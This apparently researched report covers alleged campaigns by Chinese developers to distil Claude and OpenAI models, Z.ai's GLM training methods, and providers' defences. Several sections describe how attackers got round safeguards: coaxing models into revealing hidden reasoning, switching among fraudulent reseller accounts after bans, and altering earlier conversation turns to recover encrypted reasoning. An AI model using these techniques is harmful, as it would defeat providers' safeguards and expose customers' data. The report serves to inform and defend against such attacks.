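| Moonshot | Claude Fable 5 | Training Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Several Claude models and GPT-5, in late 2025 | Improving the Qwen models |

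The agencies accused DeepSeek of running an organised campaign from late 2024 to produce training data for R1. The accusation conflicts with what DeepSeek told the reviewers of its R1 paper. The agencies also said that, because of the campaign, DeepSeek's claim to have used very little computing power was false. Distillation alone does not show this, because a developer that trains on another company's outputs may report its own computing costs accurately, even though the figure leaves out what the other company spent on the teacher model.

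What Anthropic published two days later also casts some doubt on the charge about Fable. Anthropic wrote that only one of its distillation cases involved a model of the Fable or Mythos class (Mythos is its more restricted line). It did not say which case, but its account of Moonshot names only Opus, a less capable line of Claude models, while its account of Z.ai describes an attempt that targeted Fable. The agencies may have had other information about K3, or Anthropic may have left some information out.

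It is also unclear how the agencies decided that distillation was the core of the companies' strategy. To establish that, they would have to compare what distillation contributed with what the companies gained from their own pre-training, architecture and reinforcement learning, and not just count the tokens taken from American models.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no factual or legal basis and that distillation was a neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The American companies object to false accounts and breaches of their terms, and do not dispute that the technique itself is neutral.

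### Anthropic's September figures

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report of 10 September, describes campaigns by seven Chinese companies since February. They include the three it had already accused, as well as Alibaba, Z.ai, the phone maker Xiaomi and SenseTime, a company best known for image recognition. The figures for four of them are:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
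|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The totals cover different periods, so they do not show which company collected fastest. Moonshot's total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day and Moonshot only about 250,000, if its traffic was spread over the full three months. On the same assumption, Alibaba averaged 1.6 million a day. Its busiest day had nearly 3 million exchanges, from more than 3,500 accounts. Anthropic called Alibaba's campaign the largest distillation campaign it had measured.

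The totals also include exchanges with different purposes. Alibaba used Claude to collect answers and to help build its training systems. Xiaomi had Claude grade answers and reconstruct the software environments in which its users had been working. Anthropic does not say how many of the exchanges became training examples. Developers normally discard many examples before training, so the number could be much lower than the totals.

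In February, Anthropic accused Moonshot of trying to extract reasoning traces. In September it went further, saying that Moonshot and DeepSeek had recovered traces that Anthropic had withheld, and that Alibaba had got Claude to write out its reasoning in its answers. If a court accepted this account, it would provide the evidence of extracted traces that Sokhansanj found missing from the trade-secret argument.

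### How the companies obtained Claude's answers

Most of the traffic came through resellers' proxy services, which Chinese users call "transfer stations". The resellers open thousands of accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic bans one account, the reseller replaces it with another. In February Anthropic described one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

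Alibaba had two main pools of accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies were using the same resellers.

According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no obvious link to it. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, not even MiniMax's own. Anthropic concluded that MiniMax had created the service to collect customers' exchanges with the models for training. The choice of models is weak evidence for this. Customers in China can easily buy access to Chinese models elsewhere, so a reseller interested only in profit might make the same choice.

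A developer can also buy other people's past conversations with Claude. Some proxy services and other intermediaries save their users' conversations and sell them, often without the users' knowledge. Anthropic said SenseTime had bought transcripts from such sellers and used them for distillation. Buying transcripts creates no new traffic for Anthropic to detect, and the buyer doesn't need a Claude account.

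In the report, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had passed customers' requests to Claude without telling them and presented Claude's replies as Kimi's. Over ten days, Moonshot allegedly relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, most of which appeared to be in Singapore and Japan. Anthropic said Moonshot kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It said DeepSeek did much the same, selecting customers who reached its models through coding tools such as Claude Code.

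Relaying gives a developer a large supply of real users' tasks, which it would otherwise have to invent, along with a stronger model's answers to them. It also pleases customers, who get better answers than they paid for. If the allegation is true, some people who thought they were judging Kimi or DeepSeek in those weeks were judging Claude.

Xiaomi saved customers' sessions with its MiMo models and later ran them through Claude to produce training material. It did not show Claude's answers to the customers. Most of this activity began just as a free trial of one MiMo model was ending, and Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered and then extended the trial to gather users' requests.

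The relaying compromised customers' privacy, because the material included passwords and other working credentials, internal company documents, and the names and contact details of hundreds of people. One Moonshot customer, whom Anthropic believed to be connected with the Chinese military, submitted footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras in Chengdu to find out whether a particular person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek relayed requests that exposed credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic said it did not know whether Moonshot had told its customers that their data might go to another company.

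### OpenAI's charge against Moonshot

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, described a campaign that the company had stopped two months earlier. The company said users had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning in readable form, but had not broken its encryption or gained access to other people's stored conversations.

The activity began at a low level on 1 July. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, OpenAI counted 16,000 prompts fitting the same pattern from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI shut the campaign down. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but was unsure whether all of it was connected.

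OpenAI's numbers are far smaller than Anthropic's. The 4,000 users sent an average of four prompts each over two days, while at the height of Alibaba's campaign each account sent Claude roughly 850 requests a day. But OpenAI counted only prompts that matched one extraction pattern, and Anthropic counted all the exchanges it attributed to a company, so comparing the figures does not show which American company lost more.

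Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, wrote that OpenAI had accused Moonshot of using wide-scale distillation to improve its own models. OpenAI more cautiously called the activity "consistent with" distillation. It could see people extracting reasoning, but not necessarily what they did with it afterwards.

OpenAI gave no technical evidence linking the users to Moonshot, and told Johnson that it would share nothing more "for security reasons". However, Anthropic had accused Moonshot of using a very similar technique three weeks earlier, in a campaign that also ran through July. Their agreement makes the charge more credible, but one company's conclusion may have influenced the other's, because American developers exchange information about distillation, partly through the Frontier Model Forum.

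### How far outsiders can check the charges

OpenAI and Anthropic hold the records of what users asked their models, so they are well placed to recognise thousands of accounts sending similar requests. No outsider has the data to repeat their counts. In the same September report, Anthropic linked a group of fraudulent dating apps to internet domains and a network address, and it lists these so that other investigators can look them up. The report lists no domains or addresses for the distillation campaigns and does not name MiniMax's alleged shell company.

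Identifying who was behind an account is harder than counting its requests, especially when several companies buy access from the same reseller. Anthropic's most persuasive evidence points to individuals, such as the match with the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff. Anthropic may also have seen some companies' work directly. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs, so its employees must have described parts of the project to Claude. This could explain how Anthropic knows what companies did with some of Claude's answers, although Anthropic does not say so.

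The effect on the finished models is the least documented part of the case. Anthropic said that Alibaba had used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it did not estimate how much this improved them. It also said that distillation had produced significant gains in its own research, with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. It published no results from that research, so readers cannot tell which models it tested or how large the gains were.

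The companies have not presented their evidence in court, where the accused could challenge it. A Chinese specialist in intellectual property told Caixin Global that American companies had chosen lobbying over lawsuits because neither country's law clearly defines distillation. Henderson and Lemley doubt whether AI companies could enforce their terms, which suggests a similar reason.

Both accusers have a commercial interest in the outcome. Chinese open-weight models compete with theirs at a much lower price, and Anthropic uses the campaigns to argue for export controls that would hold back its Chinese competitors. The joint advisory is not fully independent support either, since OpenAI and Anthropic had pressed for government action and the agencies may have relied on the companies' data. Defenders of distillation have interests too. Nvidia wants to sell chips to as many developers as possible,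 and Meta distils models and gives some of them away.

The accusations can be true despite the commercial motive behind them, and some of what Anthropic disclosed embarrassed the company. It admitted that banned companies had used Claude more than 150 million times in three months, that they had recovered reasoning it meant to hide, and that Alibaba had carried on after losing thousands of accounts.

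## How Z.ai used American models in building its GLM series

Anthropic devoted a separate case to Z.ai in September, after not naming it in the February accusations. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and it has released GLM models since March 2021. In January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

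Z.ai's technical reports explain its training in detail but mention American models only briefly. Anthropic says Z.ai used Claude heavily in June and July 2026. Both accounts could be accurate, because the reports cover models that Z.ai had finished by February.

### Z.ai's published training method

Z.ai wrote the two main reports, *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* (2026), with Tsinghua University. GLM-4.5 has 355 billion parameters and was trained on 23 trillion tokens before post-training, while GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens.

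Most of the pre-training text for GLM-4.5 came from English and Chinese web pages. The rest came from books, academic papers, social media and computer code. Z.ai had a language model score documents by how much educational content on mathematics and science they contained, then trained a small classifier to predict the scores. For GLM-5, it tightened the selection and says it filtered AI-generated text out of the mathematics and science documents.

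Z.ai then trained the models on longer and more specialised documents, a stage it calls mid-training. For GLM-5, this stage used about 1.55 trillion tokens, including about 10 million reported software problems, each paired with the code change that addressed it. Mid-training also used synthetic text. For GLM-4.5, Z.ai collected questions and answers from web pages and books and had "a reasoning model" write the steps between them.

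Z.ai began post-training GLM-4.5 by making three specialist models, one for reasoning, one for agent work (tasks that require tools and many steps) and one for general chat. It fine-tuned each on a small set of answers with long reasoning traces, then improved it with reinforcement learning. The specialists then produced millions of answers. Z.ai removed the faulty ones and trained a single model on the rest. Z.ai was thus distilling its own models, with the specialists as teachers and the finished GLM-4.5 as the student.

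Z.ai also distilled its agent model into itself. When reinforcement learning stopped producing gains, the team replaced the original fine-tuning examples with the improved model's answers, fine-tuned again, and went back to reinforcement learning with harder tasks.

GLM-5 went through fine-tuning and then three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent work and general conversation. Training a model on one skill can weaken others, so Z.ai added a last step in which saved copies of the model from earlier stages served as teachers. The student writes a reply $y$ to a prompt $x$, and for each token the training program computes

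$$A_t = \ln \frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.4, $A_t$ is about 0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, $A_t$ is about −0.69 and training makes it less likely. The student gets a correction for every token it generates, instead of one score for the whole reply. But the method requires the teacher's probabilities, which Z.ai has for its own models but not for Claude.

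Z.ai can use these methods to combine and preserve skills that a GLM model already has. To add new skills, it needs another source, such as reinforcement learning, human experts or a stronger model from another developer. Z.ai reports using reinforcement learning and human experts. It developed mathematics and science problems with outside annotation companies, and it used answers by human experts to make GLM-5's style less verbose and formulaic.

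### American models in Z.ai's own reports

For GLM-5's reasoning training, Z.ai says it kept mathematics and science problems that its previous model, GLM-4.7, rarely or never solved but that "stronger teacher models" such as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro could. This filter removes problems that are too easy to teach the model anything, impossibly hard, or recorded with a wrong answer.

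To apply the filter, Z.ai needed to know how the American models did on each problem. If Z.ai ran the models itself, it also had their solutions, but it does not say that it trained GLM-5 on them. Even if it did not, the filter arguably breaks OpenAI's ban on using outputs to develop competing models, because GPT-5.2's successes and failures helped determine which problems Z.ai used to train GLM-5.

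Z.ai also used o3-mini, a small OpenAI model, to grade its search agents in tests. It said that open-source graders could introduce bias and that o3-mini agreed most closely with human graders. Z.ai used the grades to measure the finished model's performance, not to train it.

Elsewhere the reports do not name the helper models. *GLM-4.5* does not identify the reasoning model used in mid-training, the "existing LLMs" (large language models) that produced examples of tool use, or the source of the first reasoning examples for the specialists. For GLM-5, unnamed language models drafted programming tasks and wrote some of the software that reads test results. These models may have been GLM models, open-weight models such as DeepSeek's R1 (whose licence permits this), or Claude or GPT.

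### A new version about every two months

GLM-5 came out on 11 February 2026, according to a later edition of *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Z.ai had released three updates by mid-August. TechBriefly covered the first on 8 April in *Z.ai launches GLM-5.1 model surpassing competitors in benchmarks* (2026), and CAISI gives the date of the second. Xu reported the third on the day it came out, in *China’s Z.AI Unveils GLM-5.3, Says It Leads Open-Source AI Models*.

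| Model | Release in 2026 | Time since previous release | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 11 February | | New base model, twice the size of GLM-4.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | Early April | About 8 weeks | Better at long programming tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June | About 10 weeks | Accepts up to a million tokens at once |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August | 8 weeks | More post-training |

Z.ai kept the parameter count at 744 billion from GLM-5 to GLM-5.3, according to its code repository, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, and the model card for *GLM-5.3*, which says the model has the same base as GLM-5.2. The updates still brought large gains. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Z.ai reported 62.0 for GLM-5.1 and 81.0 for GLM-5.2, close to the 85.0 of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

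CAISI found a wider gap on PortBench, a test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7. The test is unpublished, so developers cannot train on its questions. Across all its tests, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable as GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. It also judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model when it was released.

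GLM-5.3 is the GLM model most relevant to distillation, because Z.ai says every gain came from post-training, the part of training where another model's outputs are most useful. "Scaling post-training is all we did for GLM-5.3," the company wrote in its launch post, which Nathan Lambert quotes in Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that Z.ai claimed a 50% gain on its own programming test.

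Z.ai attributes the improvement to a wider range of training environments. An environment consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a way to check the result. Constellation Research quoted Z.ai as saying the new environments were less like coding exercises and more like "real units of expert work". In this account, Z.ai does not say who, or which model, wrote the tasks and checked the results.

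### What Anthropic says Z.ai did with Claude

According to Anthropic, Z.ai ran a system to extract Claude Opus 4.8's reasoning traces, switching among 273 fraudulent accounts to get around restrictions. Z.ai recorded the traces, then had Claude clean them up for training GLM models. Anthropic counted 770,609 exchanges passing through the cleaning system over ten days in June.

Anthropic does not explain what the cleaning involved beyond making the traces clean and uniform. A trace obtained by manipulating a model may be incomplete or include remnants of the prompt used to get it. A student model would learn to reproduce those faults along with the reasoning, so a developer has good reason to remove them first.

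The cleaning system handled about 77,000 exchanges a day, an average of 282 for each of the 273 accounts, or about one every five minutes around the clock. A programmer using a coding agent can generate hundreds of requests in a day, so a single account might not have looked unusual.

Anthropic attributed more than 3 million exchanges to Z.ai over the same ten days and said most of them were for cleaning distilled outputs. That implies at least 1.5 million cleaning exchanges, about twice the number Anthropic counted in the cleaning system. Anthropic does not explain the difference.

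Over 17 days in June and July, the total was more than 3.4 million exchanges, or about 200,000 a day, somewhat below Moonshot's average. If those 17 days include the ten-day busy period, traffic fell from roughly 300,000 exchanges a day in that period to about 60,000 a day on the other seven.

Anthropic also said that Z.ai used Claude to judge model outputs, score and filter training data, and write tasks, solutions and tests. Shortly before GLM-5.3's release, Anthropic found another campaign, aimed at hacking skills. Z.ai's researchers had turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver must break into a program to find hidden text. They collected solutions from the leading model of another American company, which Anthropic did not name, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. They had first tried Claude Fable and given up.

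Z.ai, however, calls those skills "emergent" in its model card for GLM-5.3 and says they developed faster than expected as post-training grew. GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on tests of exploiting vulnerabilities. If Anthropic is right, Z.ai had prepared training material for this kind of work, so the skills would not have been an accidental by-product of training on other things. They may still have developed faster than Z.ai expected.

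### Observation and inference

Anthropic could see the accounts, the requests and Claude's replies. When a request contained a reasoning trace and asked Claude to tidy it, the purpose was fairly clear. Anthropic had a much less direct view of what Z.ai did with the replies, and its statement that Z.ai "likely used" them throughout its training pipeline is an inference. It named three versions of Qwen that it said Alibaba had trained with Claude's reasoning, but it did not name any version of GLM.

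The dates suggest that GLM-5.3 was the first release that could have used most of the material this campaign collected. If the 17 days were consecutive and ran from June into July, they began on 15 June at the earliest. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, too early to train it on that material. GLM-5.3 came out in August after additional post-training. The timing does not show that Z.ai used the traces or that they improved the model.

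Anthropic referred to actions by Z.ai employees but, as with the other companies, did not publish the records linking the accounts to them.

### The joint advisory and Z.ai's silence

In the joint advisory of 8 September, the three security agencies said Z.ai had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop chain-of-thought reasoning, according to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Next Web reports that the agencies dated the distillation to mid-2026.

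The advisory's account of Claude matches Anthropic's on the model, the period and the interest in reasoning, though the agencies may have relied on Anthropic's data. The allegation about GPT-5.5 is new. The unnamed American model in Anthropic's account of the hacking exercises could also be an OpenAI model, but neither document establishes that.

Neither Z.ai nor the other five companies responded to a request for comment on the advisory, The Next Web reported. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Moonshot's staff had publicly defended how they built Kimi K3, but Z.ai appears to have offered no comparable defence.

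### What Z.ai would lose without Claude

The table matches the uses that Anthropic described with different training stages in Z.ai's reports. The matches are inferences from what each kind of output is good for.

| Reported use of Claude | Likely stage | Loss if access ended |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and cleaning reasoning traces | Fine-tuning, possibly mid-training | New worked solutions from a stronger model |
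| Scoring and filtering data | Preparing data, mostly for fine-tuning | A stricter check on which examples to keep |
| Judging models' outputs | Reinforcement learning and testing | Reliable grades where no automatic check exists |
| Writing tasks and solutions | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | A fast supply of difficult new tasks |
| Writing tests | Reinforcement learning for programming | Automatic checks for those tasks |
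| Grading solutions to hacking exercises | Fine-tuning for cybersecurity | Help in choosing which solutions to learn from |

Z.ai would have substitutes for all of these. It can generate traces with its own specialist models or with other developers' open-weight models. It already scores answers with fixed rules, reward models (trained to predict how good an answer is) and other language models. For GLM-5, it built more than 10,000 software-engineering environments from real projects, where existing tests could check the work.

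The traces would probably be the hardest to replace, because a GLM specialist can only produce traces for tasks it can already do. Substitutes for the other uses would mostly be slower or less accurate. For example, a weaker judge can still reject most bad answers, but it will miss more errors on difficult work, and training may then reward those errors.

If Z.ai lost access to Claude, it could keep training on the traces it had saved. But a judge in reinforcement learning has to grade each new attempt, so if Z.ai relied on Claude for this, the loss would interrupt training immediately, until another judge was ready.

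### Why a small share of the tokens can matter

Anthropic gives no token count for the exchanges. If each contained 5,000 tokens, including both the request and the reply, the 770,609 cleaning exchanges come to

$$770{,}609 \times 5{,}000 \approx 3.9 \text{ billion tokens}$$

GLM-5 was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens before post-training, about 7,400 times as many. Counting all 3.4 million exchanges gives 17 billion tokens, or 0.06% of that total. The amount of distinct reasoning would be smaller still, since a cleaning exchange contains the same trace twice, in the request and in the reply.

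Fine-tuning sets are much smaller than this. Z.ai used "millions of samples" for GLM-4.5's main fine-tuning round. If that meant 3 million and each cleaning exchange yielded one usable example, the 770,609 exchanges would equal about a quarter of the set. If Z.ai discarded nine-tenths of them, it would still have about 77,000, many times the several thousand long examples DeepSeek used to begin training R1.

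Quality can also matter more than quantity at this stage. In an experiment for GLM-4.5, Z.ai removed the half of its prompts with the shortest answers, judging those prompts to be easier. Results in mathematics and science improved by 2 to 4 per cent. Generating several answers for each of the remaining hard prompts added another 1 to 2 per cent.

Good examples also affect how much the model learns from reinforcement learning afterwards. In GLM-5's reasoning training, the model attempts each problem 32 times. Training compares each attempt's reward $R_i$ with the average for the group, $\bar{R}$, so the signal depends on $R_i - \bar{R}$. If all 32 attempts fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. When each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

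$$1-(1-p)^{32}$$

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Chance of at least one success in 32 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 512 | 6% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% |
| 1 in 20 | 81% |

Z.ai trained GLM-4.5 on some problems near the top of this range of difficulty. The model had solved none of them in eight attempts, but had solved each at least once in 512. If fine-tuning on a stronger model's traces raised the success rate on such a problem from 1 in 512 to 1 in 20, the share of groups containing a success would rise about thirteenfold for the same number of attempts.

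These success rates are only illustrative. Neither Z.ai nor Anthropic has published a comparison of GLM models trained with and without Claude's traces, so the real gain could be much smaller. But the calculation shows how losing such traces could slow a developer that does most of its own training, because it would need more attempts, and so more computing power, to learn from the same hard problems.

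## How OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures against distillation work

A provider can try to detect and block distillers, or it can make its model's outputs less useful for training. Anthropic does both and has described its measures in some detail. OpenAI has published more about how it protects its models' reasoning than about how it detects people trying to extract it.

### Classifiers that look for extraction

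In February 2026 Anthropic said it had built several classifiers, programs that distinguish extraction requests from ordinary use, including some that detect attempts to make Claude write out reasoning for use as training data. It strengthened the classifiers when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June. When Anthropic is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts that sent them.

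Distillation is often hard to detect from a single request. Anthropic published an example prompt with instructions for Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its findings with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business might send this prompt, but it becomes suspicious when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. The Frontier Model Forum warns that every extraction method it lists also has harmless uses. A distiller can have Claude mark a student model's answers against a scoring guide, just as a school can have it mark essays.

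Because extraction is rare among all requests, even an accurate classifier raises many false alarms. Suppose that 1 request in 1,000 is an extraction attempt, and that the classifier catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of honest requests. Out of a million requests:

| Type of request | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 1,000 | 950 |
| Honest | 999,000 | 999 |

The share of flags that are right is

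$$\frac{950}{950+999} \approx 0.49$$

So about half of the flagged requests come from honest customers. If 1 request in 100 were extraction, 91% of the flags would be correct, but if 1 in 10,000 were, only 9% would be. The provider can set the classifier to flag fewer requests, but it will then miss more extraction. These rates are invented for the example because Anthropic describes its classifiers but doesn't give their error rates.

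Customers notice the classifiers when Claude refuses a reasonable request. Telling Fable 5 to show its thinking can trigger a refusal in a category called "reasoning_extraction", according to *prompting claude fable 5*, a wiki page of advice for developers. The page recommends removing such instructions and using the reasoning output that Anthropic's API provides. Developers who wrote "explain your reasoning step by step" into a product when this was standard advice for getting better answers may have to rewrite those prompts.

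OpenAI also uses classifiers to look for leaked reasoning in the inputs that its models send to outside tools, before those inputs reach the customer, according to *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026), a summary of a report that OpenAI published in November.

### Linking accounts to one organisation

Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can ban them together. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank, lists four kinds of signal that a provider can use: the content of the prompts, the identity attached to the account, the network the requests come from, and how the account behaves over time.

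Linking accounts helps because the evidence against any one account may be weak. Suppose 100,000 accounts each send 20 requests in a day. A reseller controls 2,000 of them, and on each it mixes one extraction request with 19 requests from ordinary customers, so extraction is still 1 request in 1,000. The classifier from the earlier example would flag about 1,900 of the reseller's accounts at least once, but also about 1,940 of the other 98,000. If the provider banned every flagged account, about half of the banned accounts would belong to honest customers.

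Now suppose the provider can link the reseller's 2,000 accounts through shared payment cards and network addresses. The accounts have sent 40,000 requests and received about 1,940 flags, while an ordinary group of that size would receive about 40. One in 20 of the group's requests is extraction, so 98% of the flags are correct. The provider can ban the whole group, including the hundred or so accounts that had no flags that day.

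The calculation assumes that the classifier's mistakes are random, which may not be true. The classifier could flag every request from a company that sends the same harmless template 40,000 times, and the company's employees would also share a network and a payment card. The provider would have to look at what the company does before banning it.

In another investigation, Anthropic traced logins on an account with a randomly generated email address to proxies that a banned "account farm" had also used. The account was a reseller's relay with more than a dozen unrelated customers. When Anthropic bans such a relay, all its customers lose access, although some may not have known that the reseller was breaking Anthropic's rules.

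CNAS points out that resellers can obscure most of the signals but not the prompt, because the model has to read it to answer.

OpenAI has disclosed little about this part of its defences. It has not explained how it connected the accounts in the July campaign, or whether it bans related accounts as a group.

### Identity checks

In February Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. By September it could also require any user to prove their identity if its systems detected signs that they were reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country such as China, Russia or Iran. Anthropic bans accounts that fail to do so. Since 2025 OpenAI has required identification from organisations that want to use some of its most advanced models.

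An identity check is a milder response to a doubtful flag than a ban, because an honest customer can pass it and keep using the service. But customers who cannot or will not hand over personal documents lose access. The February changes probably affect students and small start-ups most, since they are less likely than large companies to have the paperwork ready.

The check is weaker against stolen accounts. If a reseller uses an access key it stole from a legitimate business, the account belongs to a real customer who may already have passed verification.

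### Sharing intelligence

A distiller can spread its requests over several providers, so each sees only part of the campaign. Anthropic has shared technical indicators with other AI developers, cloud companies and the authorities since at least February. American developers also exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, but CNAS noted in June that xAI was not a member.

Distillation can be harder to detect when it runs through a cloud company. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share customers' inputs or the model's outputs with the model's developer. This protects honest customers' privacy, but it may also prevent Anthropic from seeing a distillation campaign. Routing services such as OpenRouter, which pass each request to one of many models, can also make campaigns harder to detect because they can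 send customers' requests under their own credentials.

The law also discourages sharing. Competitors that exchange information can face antitrust complaints, and the Stored Communications Act restricts what American providers may disclose about their customers. The act has an exception for protecting a provider's rights or property, but it is unsettled whether this covers sharing across an industry. CNAS wants the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance allowing companies to share signals that do not reveal the content of prompts.

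One such signal is a hash, a short code computed from a piece of text. If two providers find matching hashes, they know they received the same prompt, and neither has to show it to the other. An ordinary hash changes completely when one word changes, so companies would need a type that stays similar for similar texts. CNAS proposes a shared database of hashes, modelled on one that technology companies use to remove terrorist material.

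### Summaries in place of full reasoning

Classifiers and bans don't work against a distiller who goes unnoticed, so providers also hide the model's reasoning trace and show a summary instead. OpenAI has done this since its first reasoning model in 2024. According to AWS's documentation page *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary, and customers who wanted the full text had to ask their account team. A separate model writes the summary.

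By default, Fable 5.1 returns an empty block where the reasoning would be, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Fable 5.1*. Developers can choose to receive a summary or only short progress updates. Without either, users may see nothing for some time during a long task.

Several studies have measured how much a student model loses when it does not get the full trace. In *Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026), researchers trained a student to carry out tasks on websites by imitating a stronger model. The teacher's reasoning came in blocks of about 1,000 characters on average. The researchers shortened or removed these blocks and trained the student again:

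| Reasoning in the training examples | Tasks the student completed |
|---|---|
| Full text | 41.5% |
| None | 33.6% |
| First 500 characters of each block | 31.0% |
| First 250 characters of each block | 26.8% |

When trained without the teacher's reasoning, the student kept about four-fifths of its score because it could still copy the teacher's actions. Cutting the reasoning short lowered the score more than removing it entirely, and the researchers think this is because the student learned to stop reasoning partway through. A distiller can avoid the additional loss by deleting incomplete reasoning before training.

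These figures do not show directly how much worse a student would do if trained on summaries, because a summary is complete. In a closer comparison from the same study, the researchers gave the teacher a larger budget for thinking. Its visible reasoning did not get longer, and a student trained on that version completed only 24.4% of the tasks. The researchers suggest that the teacher did more hidden thinking and condensed it more in the reasoning it showed. They did not test this, and the teacher's actions may also have differed.

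A student can still learn a lot from summaries. In *CoT-Proxy* (2026), researchers trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on an open-weight teacher's work, with summaries in place of the teacher's reasoning. The student solved 21.7% of the programming problems in SWE-bench, a test based on real software faults. With its own reasoning switched off, it solved only 5.1%, while the same change barely lowered the untrained model's score. Training on summaries had therefore improved how the student used reasoning. The researchers also trained a smaller student on summaries shuffled so that each was attached to the wrong step, and concluded that the benefit came from the summaries' content.

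OpenAI ran its own comparison on programming and defensive security work. O'Shei reports that student models trained on exact reasoning traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, and kept their lead after a small amount of reinforcement learning. He gives no figure for the difference. Together, the experiments suggest that summaries make distillation less productive but do not prevent it, and that the size of the effect depends on how much the summary leaves out.

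Hiding a model's reasoning also deprives honest users of information. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) notes that people use the reasoning to judge whether they can trust an answer. O'Shei, a software developer, adds that customers pay for the hidden tokens. He is most concerned about agents that work for long periods without supervision. Reasoning is not always a reliable account of what a model is doing, but it often contains the first sign that something has gone wrong, and an operator who can see it may be able to stop the agent before it deletes something important.

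### Encrypted reasoning and preserved thinking

In a conversation with many turns, Claude works better if it can refer to its earlier reasoning. To make this possible while keeping the reasoning hidden, Anthropic sends it to the developer in encrypted form, as a "thinking block". The developer's software can't read the block but returns it with the next request, and Anthropic's system decrypts it for Claude.

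According to Anthropic, some Chinese developers nevertheless obtained reasoning it had hidden. Its main response is "preserved thinking", which it introduced with Fable 5.1. When a developer sends a thinking block back, the API now checks that the messages, tools and system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) before it are the same as they were originally. If any have changed, the API returns an error. Anthropic says altering the earlier part of a conversation is a common technique in distillation campaigns.

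Anthropic first applied the rule to new customers, because it finds the most distillation-related abuse among them. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, the rule applies only to accounts opened on or after 31 August 2026, according to Anthropic's help page *Preserved thinking*. On Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, it applies to everyone. The rule also covers customers who reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, so it works even where Anthropic cannot see the traffic well enough to spot a campaign.

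Two related restrictions limit where a thinking block can go:

- On Mythos 5.2, Fable 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that created a block, or an account linked to it, can use it. A distiller that moves to new accounts after a ban can't take its stored blocks along. The restriction also protects honest users who share a transcript, because the hidden reasoning may contain private information.
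- Models earlier than Fable 5.1 cannot read its blocks. Anthropic restricts such transfers partly because weaker models have weaker safeguards.

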